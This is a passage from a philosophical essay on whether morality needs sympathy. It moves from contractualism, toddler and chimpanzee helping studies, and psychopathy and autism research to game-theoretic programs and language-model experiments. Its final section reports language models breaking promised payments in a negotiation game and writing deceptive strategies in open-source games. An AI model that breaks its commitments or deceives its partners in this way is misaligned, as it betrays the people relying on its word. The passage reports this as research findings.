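The test doesn't help the infant in the basket, because she has no relationships to test. If a family took her in, she would need a great deal from them for years. She wouldn't be exploiting them, since she can't do otherwise, but the test gives them no reason to take her in. Hampton's belief in the worth of persons does give them a reason, but that reason doesn't depend on the idea of a contract.

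### Trustees

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon suggested that we can justify a principle to a being that cannot speak for itself by asking whether a trustee acting on its behalf could reasonably reject the principle. He argued that infancy is normally a stage in the life of someone who will be able to judge reasons, so we already owe infants a justification. He also thought that being born to human parents was a strong reason to give the same status to people who will never have that ability, and he denied that this was mere prejudice in favour of our own species. A trustee for the infant in the basket would certainly reject a principle that allowed the villagers to leave her on the road, since they could easily carry her indoors.

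Carruthers objects to a similar proposal for animals, in which some of Rawls's parties would represent animals as a lawyer might represent a dog in a dispute over its owner's will. He argues that nobody would appoint these representatives without already believing that animals deserve protection, and the contract was supposed to explain such beliefs. He also sees nothing to stop people from appointing representatives for mountains and ancient buildings. That worry is easier to answer, because mountains and buildings can't suffer and have no point of view to represent.

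The charge of circularity is more serious, but Scanlon can accept much of it. He uses his test to work out what we owe those already within this part of morality, and he gives separate reasons for deciding who they are. The trustee speaks for the infant, but the infant counts for other reasons. Scanlon is less definite about animals, though he thinks an animal's pain gives us a reason to prevent it whether or not we owe the animal a justification.

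The islanders don't need a trustee, because they can state their own objections, and giving them one could be dangerous. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations called the welfare of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilisation", and the victors of the First World War divided the defeated empires' colonies among themselves on those terms. The islanders' problem is that the invaders won't listen, and a trustee chosen by the invaders is unlikely to change that.

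### Recognising another human being

Hampton and Scanlon both assume that people matter before they have agreed to anything. The English philosopher David Wiggins tried to find the source of this conviction in human nature. In *Solidarity and the Root of the Ethical* (2008), he argues that Hume, who built morality from benevolence, self-love and convention, missed a form of recognition as old as benevolence. When we come across another person, we recognise without reflection a being who will try to make sense of us as we try to make sense of them. Wiggins takes an example from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who observed that we don't step aside for a passer-by in the same way that we step aside to avoid a billboard.

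Wiggins uses this recognition to explain why unprovoked violence and the ill-treatment of defenceless people horrify us before we have reasoned about them. He calls the bond it creates solidarity, and he explains what it requires by comparing it to a rule in Roman law that sometimes let a creditor claim a whole debt from any one of several debtors. Similarly, each human being can claim something in full from every other. This is mostly restraint from murder, injury and plunder, though Wiggins adds duties to make amends for such wrongs and to offer strangers safe conduct and hospitality. The bond does not depend on agreement or sympathy. Wiggins thinks benevolence needs it as a check, because someone who cares only about the general happiness may be willing to sacrifice a few people for the good of many.

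On this view, the islanders have a clear claim, because taking away what a person's life depends on offends against solidarity. But the passage Wiggins quotes comes from Weil's essay on the *Iliad*, where Weil goes on to say that people lose this influence over others when a moment's impatience could end their lives, and that others then move about as if they were not there. Conquerors often behave this way, so recognition is most likely to fail the islanders when they most need it. Wiggins grants that people have suspended recognition countless times, but he offers it as a root of morality, and it can be one even if it sometimes fails.

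It is less clear what solidarity does for the infant in the basket. Anyone who hurt her would horrify us, but she can't yet consent or refuse, as Weil's passer-by can. Because strangers mainly owe each other restraint, Wiggins gives a firmer reason for not harming her than for bringing her up. Carruthers asks for more than restraint. In *Utilitarianism and Contractualism*, an earlier chapter of his book, he takes up Peter Singer's example of a man who could save a drowning child at the cost of muddy clothes and being late for work. Carruthers argues that rational agents would agree to come to care enough about other people's welfare to do their fair share to relieve suffering. For someone, that share presumably includes picking up the infant.

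Wiggins describes a bond between human beings as human beings, and he does not explain the standing of other creatures. Most people also flinch at the howl of a beaten dog before they can reflect, and a dog spends much of its life trying to make sense of its owners. If our horror at cruelty to people is evidence of a primitive bond with them, it is hard to see why our horror at cruelty to dogs is not evidence of a bond with dogs. Hume's imaginary creatures are a harder case, because they would understand exactly what we were doing to them but might not look human enough to make us step aside. Carruthers would include them because they can reason. Wiggins would first have to decide whether we are responding to the human form or to the mind we take to be behind it.

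## What children, apes, psychopathy and autism show about sympathy

Midgley thought that common rules require active sympathy. Kant's example of a man who helps others from duty alone suggests that she was wrong, but the man is hypothetical. Psychologists have since studied how kindness develops in real children and apes. They have also studied adults who seem to lack concern for other people, and adults who find it hard to tell what other people think or feel.

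### Toddlers and chimpanzees who help

In 2006 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello described an experiment in which 24 toddlers, all 18 months old, watched an adult struggle with small tasks. For example, he dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it, or walked into the doors of a closed cupboard with his arms full of magazines. Most of the toddlers helped at least once, and *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* notes that they did so without praise or other reward. Three young chimpanzees helped with some of the tasks but not with others.

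Those chimpanzees were raised by people and might simply have been doing what their keepers had taught them. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, therefore tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with a man they hardly knew. A second experimenter pulled a stick out of the man's hand and left it where the chimpanzee could reach it but the man could not. In front of some chimpanzees the man reached for the stick, and in front of others he only looked at it. He offered some of them a piece of banana in exchange. Another 36 toddlers saw much the same scene with a pen, and their reward was a cube for a game they enjoyed. Each chimpanzee and each child had ten chances to help.

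When the experimenter reached for the object, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 toddlers handed it over at least once. Both species helped less when the experimenter only looked at it, and offering a reward made no difference. The toddlers were quicker, with 77 per cent of their helping coming in the first half-minute, before the experimenter called their names, compared with 47 per cent for the chimpanzees.

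Warneken and colleagues then made helping harder for those who had already helped. The chimpanzees had to climb two and a half metres to fetch the stick, and the toddlers had to get over obstacles. Both went on helping, but this time it made no difference whether the experimenter reached for the object. Warneken and colleagues suggest that the helpers already knew he wanted it, though a sceptic might say they had learned a game of fetch. The chimpanzees hardly ever put the stick within reach when nobody was there, so they were not doing it just because they enjoyed moving sticks.

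In the last experiment, one chimpanzee tried to open a door with food behind it, and another could free the door by releasing a chain. Sometimes the food was behind a different door, so releasing the chain did not help. By the last two trials, the helpers released it 89 per cent of the time when this was useful and 39 per cent when it wasn't, and they did not beg for a share afterwards. But there were only nine helpers, all of which had already mastered the mechanism, and they lived in the same group as the animals they helped. The experimenters never let a pair swap roles, but the chimpanzee that was helped might still have returned the favour later, for example by grooming the helper.

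In earlier experiments, chimpanzees that could deliver food to another chimpanzee had shown no interest in doing so. Warneken and colleagues think those animals were too busy getting food for themselves, and that their partners did nothing to show they needed help. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request* (2009), Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka put pairs of chimpanzees in adjacent booths and gave each the tool that the other needed. The chimpanzees passed tools across, mostly when their partner asked. They seem more willing to help when asked than to look for others who need help.

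These experiments show that a toddler or a chimpanzee will act on someone else's goal for no obvious gain, but the motive is less clear. A child may hand over a pen because she feels for the person who lost it, or because she likes to see things finished, and Warneken and colleagues left open how far empathy drove the chimpanzees. The toddlers, at least, don't seem to be bargaining, since *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reports that rewarding toddlers for helping makes them less helpful. It also reports that some psychologists trace toddlers' pleasure in helping to happy experiences with other people. An 18-month-old has been fed and cuddled for a year and a half, so even at this age nobody can observe kindness apart from upbringing.

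### Infants and helpful puppets

Psychologists have therefore looked at younger children. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (2007) showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character then pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered these two characters, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

The result mattered because the infants were bystanders. Hume and Midgley both thought that moral judgment involves caring what happens to other people, and these babies apparently took sides in a stranger's affairs before they could talk. But a preference for helpers need not come from sympathy. Babies depend on other people for everything, so even the most selfish baby would benefit from staying close to someone helpful.

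Doubts soon arose about whether infants had the preference at all. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) pointed out that the climber bounced up and down after reaching the top, and argued that infants simply liked the character they associated with the bouncing. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) tested this explanation against her own and found that infants preferred the helper when the climber gazed towards its goal. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tried to repeat the original result with detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

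*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a much larger test by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. The test involved 37 laboratories and 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. Just over 49 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a faceless object up or down the hill, about 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 per cent. The original study had found the preference in 26 of 28 infants, and an effect that large is very unlikely to disappear in a sample of hundreds.

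This does not prove that infants are indifferent to helpfulness. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a 2026 study, found that infants looked longer at helpers. It used a scene with a ball instead of a hill and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be a more sensitive measure, since an infant who reaches gets only one choice, but it is also harder to interpret, because people can look longer at something without liking it. For now, there is much better evidence that children help in their second year than that they judge others in their first.

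### Sympathy or partnership

Even if toddlers and chimpanzees care a little about other people's troubles, handing over a stick is much less than morality requires. The primatologist Frans de Waal and Tomasello disagree about what else it requires.

De Waal argued in *Good Natured* (1996) and *Primates and Philosophers* (2006) that human morality grew out of feelings we share with other apes. He had watched chimpanzees put an arm around the loser of a fight, share food and reconcile after quarrels. He used "veneer theory" for the opposite view, that morality is a thin coat of culture over a selfish nature. In *With a Little Help from a Friend*, a commentary on the experiments in Uganda, he counted it as a strength that all three supported the same conclusion. He held that sympathy is the base of morality and that reasoning and social pressure build on it, which is very close to Midgley's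 own account.

Tomasello accepts that apes feel sympathy but thinks it produced only half of morality. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he suggests that early humans eventually could no longer find enough food alone. Each needed a partner to hunt large animals, as in Rousseau's stag hunt, and so had a stake in that partner's health. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports his view that people who depend on each other like this have a "direct interest" in helping anyone they may later need as a partner. But hunters also had to choose good partners and be chosen by them. They began to make joint commitments to hunt, and a hunter whose partner wandered off halfway could protest at being let down. Tomasello calls this a second-personal morality, a term he borrows from Darwall. Larger groups later turned such understandings between two people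 into rules for everyone.

Tomasello uses the word "interest" to explain why natural selection favoured people who helped their partners. This does not make his hunters egoists, because they may have thought only of a partner's broken leg when they helped. Dawkins and Midgley argued for several years over the same confusion between evolutionary advantage and motive.

An experiment from 2011 supports Tomasello's division between kindness and fairness. Katharina Hamann, Warneken, Tomasello and a colleague had pairs of small children get toys from an apparatus that gave one child more than the other. Three-year-olds evened out the shares much more often when they had pulled the toys in together than when they had worked separately or found the toys waiting. Working together did not have this effect on chimpanzees. Children seem to regard what they produce together as belonging to both of them.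 But upbringing may explain some of the difference, because the children, unlike the chimpanzees, came from families and nurseries where adults often talk about sharing.

*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) raises a related objection to Tomasello's account of helping. If obligatory teamwork made human beings helpful, chimpanzees should be much less helpful, yet they do about as well as children in similar experiments. The objection is fair about helping, but it doesn't apply to the evidence about sharing.

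Both accounts support Midgley's modest claim that human morality did not begin with egoists. Tomasello's gives less support to her claim that sympathy makes common standards possible. If chimpanzees have sympathy but nobody has seen them hold one another to a standard of fairness, something other than sympathy must explain the standard. But the hunters he describes cared about each other before they made any commitments, so he has not described a morality without sympathy.

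### Knowing a rule, caring about it and keeping it

A person who lacked sympathy and nothing else would help show whether a moral agent needs sympathy. Philosophers have often thought that psychopaths are such people. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist that the psychologist Robert Hare developed. *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard, 2013) describes two groups of symptoms on the checklist. People with symptoms in the first group are glib, manipulative and remorseless, and show little regard for anyone's feelings. The second group includes impulsiveness, early crime and an inability to set realistic goals or keep to them.

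The second group makes psychopaths poor stand-ins for the egoists of contract theory, who are supposed to be prudent. A man who robs a petrol station opposite the police station on a whim is imprudent as well as unkind. If he is a bad member of a moral community, his lack of sympathy may not be the reason.

Philosophers also confuse several ways in which a psychopath might fail morally. A man who spends his daughter's school fees on drink may know that this is wrong and care about it bitterly. Another man knows the rule but keeps it only because his wife checks the account. Studies of psychopathy have mostly measured whether people know moral rules, but philosophers are mainly interested in whether people care about them.

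The British psychologist James Blair carried out the most influential of these studies in 1995, using a test for children that *Psychopaths and blame* describes. Children as young as three say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone or pulling their hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. They treat the first rule as conventional and the second as moral. Blair gave the test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes those he studied as psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having psychopathic disorder.

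The psychopaths failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They tended to say that everything, including talking in class, was wrong whatever the authorities allowed. Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy. Most children see that a blow hurts, and so understand why a teacher's permission doesn't make it acceptable. On Blair's account, a person who is unmoved by the victim's pain can tell the two sorts of rule apart only by memory. But the psychopaths he studied were locked up, and may have given strict answers to improve their chances of release.

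Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) removed that incentive by giving 109 prisoners a mixed list of acts and telling them how many were wrong even without a rule against them, so that a prisoner could not do well by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts. Intelligence and some parts of the psychopathy checklist did, including the part that covers shallow feeling. These results leave room for some connection between coldness and moral understanding, but they do not support the claim that psychopaths in general cannot tell a moral rule from a convention.

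Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) had tested moral knowledge in another way, by asking psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy volunteers about dilemmas in which someone could save several people by harming one. All three groups thought it worse to do the harm with one's own hands, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched the others'. The paper's title says that psychopaths know right from wrong "but don't care". The experiment supports the first half of that claim, at least for the 14 psychopaths in it, but did not measure whether they cared.

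Other results are mixed. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists several studies that agree with Cima's and several that found psychopathic people readier to sacrifice one person for the greater number. It found that people with strong psychopathic traits gave ordinary answers about whether such a sacrifice was acceptable but were more willing than others to say they would make it, which helps to explain the disagreement. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some people for their own opinion of an act and others for society's opinion. Psychopathic traits seemed to affect both people's personal standards and their understanding of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling. It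 asked members of the public about frightening people as well as injuring them, because frightening someone is wrong mainly because of how the victim feels. Psychopathic traits did affect their judgments.

Justin Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) combined the earlier studies and found only weak relations between psychopathy and people's moral decisions and reasoning. The larger of the two correlations was about 0.16, which would account for less than 3 per cent of the variation between people. Someone's psychopathy score is therefore of very little use in predicting how they will answer questions about right and wrong.

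Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths (2020) went further. They reviewed research that used Hare's checklist and found little support for the belief that people with high scores have no conscience. This criticism applies to parts of Bollard's case that psychopaths don't care. She cites studies in which psychopaths had unusually weak bodily reactions to faces and voices in distress, but she also cites Ted Bundy's boast about his own cold heart. Bundy was a serial killer who wanted to impress an interviewer, so his boast is poor evidence of what other people with the same diagnosis feel.

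The critique is a problem for both sides. If most people with the diagnosis have some sympathy and some conscience, then their crimes don't show what happens to a person without sympathy, and their correct answers about right and wrong don't show that such a person could understand morality. Philosophers may need to go back to treating the person without sympathy as imaginary, like Kant's cold man.

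### Autism and the motive of duty

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the Australian philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopathy with autism. Autistic people often have difficulty working out what others think and feel, and many psychologists described this as a lack of empathy. Yet they do not seem to be amoral. Kennett argued roughly as follows:

1. Psychopaths lack empathy and are amoral.
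2. Autistic people lack empathy too.
3. Many autistic people are nevertheless conscientious moral agents.
4. So a lack of empathy cannot explain why psychopaths are amoral, and empathy is not necessary for moral agency.
5. What autistic people have and psychopaths lack is "reverence for reason", a concern to do what there is good reason to do.

Kennett concluded that autism supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's. One of her examples was Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist who described predicting what people would do by replaying scenes in her memory like videotapes. Another was Jim Sinclair, who is also autistic and once met a person sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but had to reason out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett took this as a plain case of someone who wanted to do the right thing, whatever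 that turned out to be.

Bollard attacked the second premise. Psychologists use "cognitive empathy" for the ability to work out another person's state of mind, which a confidence trickster needs, and "affective empathy" for emotional reactions to that state, including sympathy. Bollard argued that autistic people have trouble with cognitive empathy but largely keep affective empathy, and that the reverse is true of psychopaths. In one study, 25 psychopaths understood the motives of characters in stories as well as 25 other people did.

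She drew her evidence about autism partly from an experiment in which parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice, but when they did, they showed concern and tried to comfort the parent as often as the others. In another study, autistic adults were worse at guessing what people in photographs felt, but once the experimenters told them, they reacted as strongly as anyone else. A boy named Jerry walked ten miles back to his hotel from a Mexican border town without telling his family, who searched for him all day. It had not occurred to him that they would worry. Bollard compares such cases with those of children born blind, who can also seem unresponsive because they can't see how other people feel.

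On this evidence, Kennett has not found a moral agent without sympathy. Sinclair may have acted from duty, wanted to fit in, or felt sorry for someone in tears. Bollard points out that nobody can tell from the story which motive Sinclair had, and that we can count it as evidence for Kant only if we already assume the motive was duty. She agrees with Kennett that moral agents need reverence for reason, but thinks they also need feeling for others, which helps them notice when someone needs help.

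The philosopher Victoria McGeer raised a different objection in *Varieties of moral agency* (2008). She accepted that autistic people often think about morality in an unusually principled way, but denied that they do so by reason alone, without feeling. She distinguished three kinds of concern that can support a moral life: concern for other people, which grows out of early attachment; concern for one's place in a social group; and a longing for order and meaning in the world. She suggested that the last is especially strong in many autistic people, who may feel disturbed when a rule is broken. If so, a follower of Hume can still say that morality rests on feeling, provided he includes feelings other than sympathy.

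McGeer's reply is a good one against anyone who thinks duty moves people without emotion, but Kant did not quite think that, since he too required moral feeling. The reply also helps Midgley less than it first appears to, because a love of order is not sympathy. Another difficulty is that someone troubled only by disorder may be as upset by a crooked picture as by a broken promise, and so seems to have missed why the promise matters. Kennett could say that anyone who understands the difference must be responding to a reason.

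### Misunderstanding in both directions

Some philosophers drew harsher conclusions than Kennett from the same premise. According to Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), Deborah Barnbaum argued that autistic people lack moral capacity altogether and so fall outside the moral community. The reasoning was that we can't act for the good of others unless we know what is good for them, which requires understanding them.

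Critical Neurodiversity replies that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. An autistic woman may not see that her colleague is offended, but the colleague may also take her flat voice for boredom when she is frightened. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, named this the double empathy problem in 2012. He attributes the misunderstanding to differences in how the two people express themselves, and holds that observers then blame only the person in the minority.

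The evidence for this view is mixed so far. Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic adults to act out scenes with two triangles, such as one mocking or coaxing the other. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising the scenes when autistic people had made them. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had 72 people pass a story from person to person along chains of eight. Chains of autistic people kept as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. When Crompton and others repeated the experiment with 311 people in 2025, the mixed chains did no worse than the rest. So autistic people may not understand each other especially well, but neither of the story experiments suggests that they are poor at passing on what someone has told them.

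Many moral agents have difficulty understanding unfamiliar people, so that difficulty can't disqualify someone from moral agency. A person who misreads someone can ask, and wanting to ask shows the concern that Barnbaum's conclusion denies. *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, by Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith, asked why autistic people have a sense of morality and psychopaths do not, if both have a deficit of empathy. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* starts from the same contrast and cites much evidence that at least many autistic people have moral understanding and are rightly held accountable. Distinguishing between understanding people and caring about them resolves most of de Vignemont and Frith's puzzle.

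Autistic people may be *better* moral agents in one respect. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* argues that they generally care about being able to justify their actions to others, but depend less on other people's approval of particular judgments. If everyone else in an office has agreed to pad their expenses, a colleague who insists on the rule may irritate the rest, but she is harder to corrupt. Scanlon's nurse, who reported the surgeon and lost her friends, had the same strength. An autistic person who wants to be justified to others but has little interest in being popular with them is a real example of how the first wish can exist without the second.

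### One cold member and a cold community

Kennett's argument would matter a good deal even if someone repaired its second premise. Suppose researchers found a woman who had never felt sympathy for anyone but kept her promises, objected when people cheated her neighbours, and felt guilty when she broke a rule. Her case would refute the view that every moral agent needs sympathy. Midgley could still say that a community made up only of such people would never have had any rules for her to follow.

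This is because everyone in these studies grew up among people who did sympathise. Other people fed the woman when she was a baby and taught her the words "fair" and "sorry". Her teachers minded when one child hurt another, so she could learn what counts as a wrong from their reactions. Similarly, a child who has missed her measles vaccination may stay healthy in a village where all the other children are vaccinated, but we can't infer from her health what would happen if nobody were.

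She would also depend on other people as an adult. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* discusses McGeer's later view that our ability to respond to moral reasons needs constant support from those around us, who praise, complain and ask for explanations. If this is right, people without sympathy may behave well partly because their friends and colleagues keep reminding them what matters. Autistic people depend less on such approval, which suggests that not everyone needs equally strong support, although autistic people also learned their rules from others.

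The same limit applies to evidence on the other side. When a man with strong psychopathic traits swindles his sister, we learn that one person who doesn't care can do a lot of damage among people who trust him. But people who were all as cold as he is, and knew it, would be unlikely to trust him with their savings, so we can't infer from this case how he would behave among them.

Studying a larger group would not easily settle whether people without sympathy could form a moral community. A prison wing full of psychopaths would still have guards, and its inmates would be impulsive as well as unsympathetic, so their impulsiveness might explain any failure to cooperate. A community of autistic people would not test the question, because its members would have plenty of sympathy. The students in the public-goods experiments had ordinary feelings, and even Warneken's orphaned chimpanzees had kind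 keepers. Researchers could not ethically raise a generation of children without affection to see whether they would invent justice.

The evidence about human beings and apes supports Midgley's account of how human morality began, but suggests she was too strict if she meant that each member of a community must feel for every other. It hardly bears on her claim about a whole society of egoists. To test that claim, we would need large numbers of agents that had no upbringing and whose motives we could set in advance, and we would have to leave them to deal with one another.

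## How artificial agents bargain, cooperate and break agreements

Computer programs are close to the agents that such a test needs. A programmer can write a self-interested agent in a few lines of code, copy it a thousand times and let the copies interact. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, fit less well because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people constantly promise, complain and apologise. Either kind of agent can announce an action and then fail to perform it, and in that sense can make and break a promise, whether or not it means anything by the words.

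### Danielson's programs

The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), turned Gauthier's constrained maximizers into programs and entered them in tournaments of simple games, where they did better than amoral competitors. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already run tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps 1994) reports that Danielson spent most of a weekend on a program he was sure would beat Tit for Tat, but it didn't. He still refused to call Tit for Tat moral, because it cooperates only for later gains. He wanted programs that would cooperate in a single game, so he wrote ones that could work out each other's strategies before moving.

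Gauthier's agent became a *conditional cooperator*, which cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. Danielson thought it missed a chance to exploit programs that cooperate whatever anyone does to them, since it gains nothing by cooperating in return. His *reciprocal cooperator* exploits those programs and cooperates only with programs that would otherwise defect. Philipps compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who charges everyone a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who charges a fair price only to customers who haggle.

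With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each program scores as follows against each of the others and against a copy of itself.

| | Meets unconditional cooperator | Meets defector | Meets conditional cooperator | Meets reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
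| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The reciprocal cooperator wins by one point, which it gains by exploiting the unconditional cooperator. Without unconditional cooperators, it would do no better than Gauthier's agent. Philipps points out that when two reciprocal cooperators meet, neither can safely commit first, because the other would exploit it. If both end up defecting, the total in the bottom row falls to 7 and the advantage disappears. Philipps suggests a default rule that two players with the same strategy cooperate whenever the strategy doesn't determine what they should do. Danielson had proposed a narrower rule of this kind.

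Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson answered that conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, and that defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators, much as Mackie had said that Suckers help Cheats to survive. A society of reciprocal cooperators would eliminate both unconditional cooperators and defectors, like a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Philipps said that in human terms this would mean removing asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack, and concluded that the attempt to derive morality from rationality had failed.

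He also doubted that Danielson's rule was more rational than Gauthier's. Haggling wastes time, and department stores with fixed prices prospered because customers could trust them. Besides, someone can always write another program that defects against reciprocal cooperators for exploiting the innocent, and the exploitation may then no longer benefit them.

### Programs that read each other

Gauthier's people had to judge one another from faces and gossip, but a program can read another program's text. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined two people who each hand a program to a shared computer. Each program can examine the other before it chooses a move in a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both people hand in this one:

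*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each person gets 2. If either person had handed in a program with a different text, the other program would have defected, and the person who switched would have got at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, and Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the method of comparing texts to three earlier works, the oldest from 1984.

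Readable code therefore takes the place of translucency in Gauthier's argument. Programs that match texts always recognise each other, and defectors can never exploit them, so *p* is 1 and *q* is 0 in his calculation. If a proportion *r* of the population runs the matching program and everyone else defects, a matching program has an expected payoff of 1 + *r* and a defector has 1. The matching program does better however small *r* is. A few cooperators could therefore start an honest society, whereas a few of Gauthier's people could do so only if they were very good judges of character.

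All this works only if the computer runs the same text that the other program reads. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees that. A company that published its agent's instructions could secretly run a different version, so other people would again have to judge its character.

Tennenholtz proved a version of the folk theorem for programs that read each other's code and meet only once, so these programs can sustain unfair arrangements as well as fair ones. Adam and Eve could both submit a program that makes Adam always cooperate and lets Eve defect with a probability of one third. Adam would expect 1⅓ and Eve 2⅓, as in their village, and neither could gain by submitting something else. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

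Matching texts is a crude way to recognise an honest partner. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if someone adds a comment to one copy of a program, the other copy will defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change its behaviour. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that simulate each other instead, and so treat two programs alike if they act alike. Two such programs might simulate each other forever. One remedy is for each to cooperate outright in a small fraction of cases, chosen at random, and otherwise to simulate the other and copy its move. Eventually a program in the chain of simulations cooperates outright, and all the others copy it.

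### Strategies in plain English

Understanding unfamiliar code has proved much harder for programs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, mentions a 2013 open tournament in which the three most successful programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass replaced code with short documents in English. In each round, one player, the dictator, can split 60 units equally with the other player or take them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Glass's scoring makes each extra unit worth less than the one before, so receiving one 30-unit share makes up for giving away about five.

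The winner, Mirror, shares with those who would share with it, and scored 59.05. Cooperation Coalition, a relative of Danielson's monster, finished second with 59.01. It takes from exploiters and from anyone who shares with them. The strategy that always shares came second to last, and the one that always takes came last with about 40.4. These scores follow from the decisions Glass published.

Chivalry, which came third, treats every player as that player would treat someone who always shares. It therefore took from Cooperation Coalition, which exploited the one strategy that always shared. If Cooperation Coalition had spared that strategy, it would have given up about 0.7 points, gained about 3.4 from Chivalry, and won. Glass calculates that exploiting the innocent raises a player's score only when they outnumber their defenders by more than about five to one. Bargainers without sympathy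 could thus have a reason to spare those who can't retaliate, if somebody else will retaliate for them.

This tournament used ready-made strategies, so it compares rules and does not show what a language model would choose for itself. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs and found cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies among them.

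### Promises and enforced contracts

Nobody can yet predict a language model's conduct by reading its code, as one can with an if-then rule. So when two models make an agreement, whichever performs first takes a risk, like the parties Hobbes described. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a board game around that risk in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*.

Two players try to cross a board of sixteen squares from one corner to the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player pays a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green ones. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who never gets there scores nothing. In the main version, players can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves instead of handing over chips in advance, and they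 can break those promises.

The 80 boards differ in how much the players need each other. On 20 of them, both players can reach the goal alone, and on another 20, neither can. On the remaining 40, the red player can manage alone but the blue player needs help. Wyse and colleagues told six language models to maximise their own scores and had each play against a copy of itself. The results without contracts were as follows.

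| Model | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both reached the goal | Promised payments not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 82% | 1% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.97 | 95% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 43% | 23% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 44% | 39% |
| Llama Scout | 0.84 | 71% | 53% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 26% | 94% |

All six models had the same instruction to look after themselves, so the instruction can't explain why one failed to pay 1 per cent of the time and another 94 per cent. The difference must come from training or skill. Skill may well explain some cases, because a player that runs out of chips breaks its promise just as one that withholds them does. Reliability did not guarantee success. Llama Scout failed to make about half of its promised payments, yet both its players reached the goal far more often than GPT-4.1's did.

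Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In the most successful version, a separate model turned the agreed terms into a list of squares, and the game transferred the chips whenever a player entered a listed square. A player that didn't have the chips it owed lost all its points. Averaged over the six models, the joint score rose from 0.77 of the maximum to 0.89. This result fits Hobbes's view, since the game acted as a sovereign that enforced the contract without fail. But the players couldn't refuse these transfers, so the higher scores aren't evidence that they had become more trustworthy.

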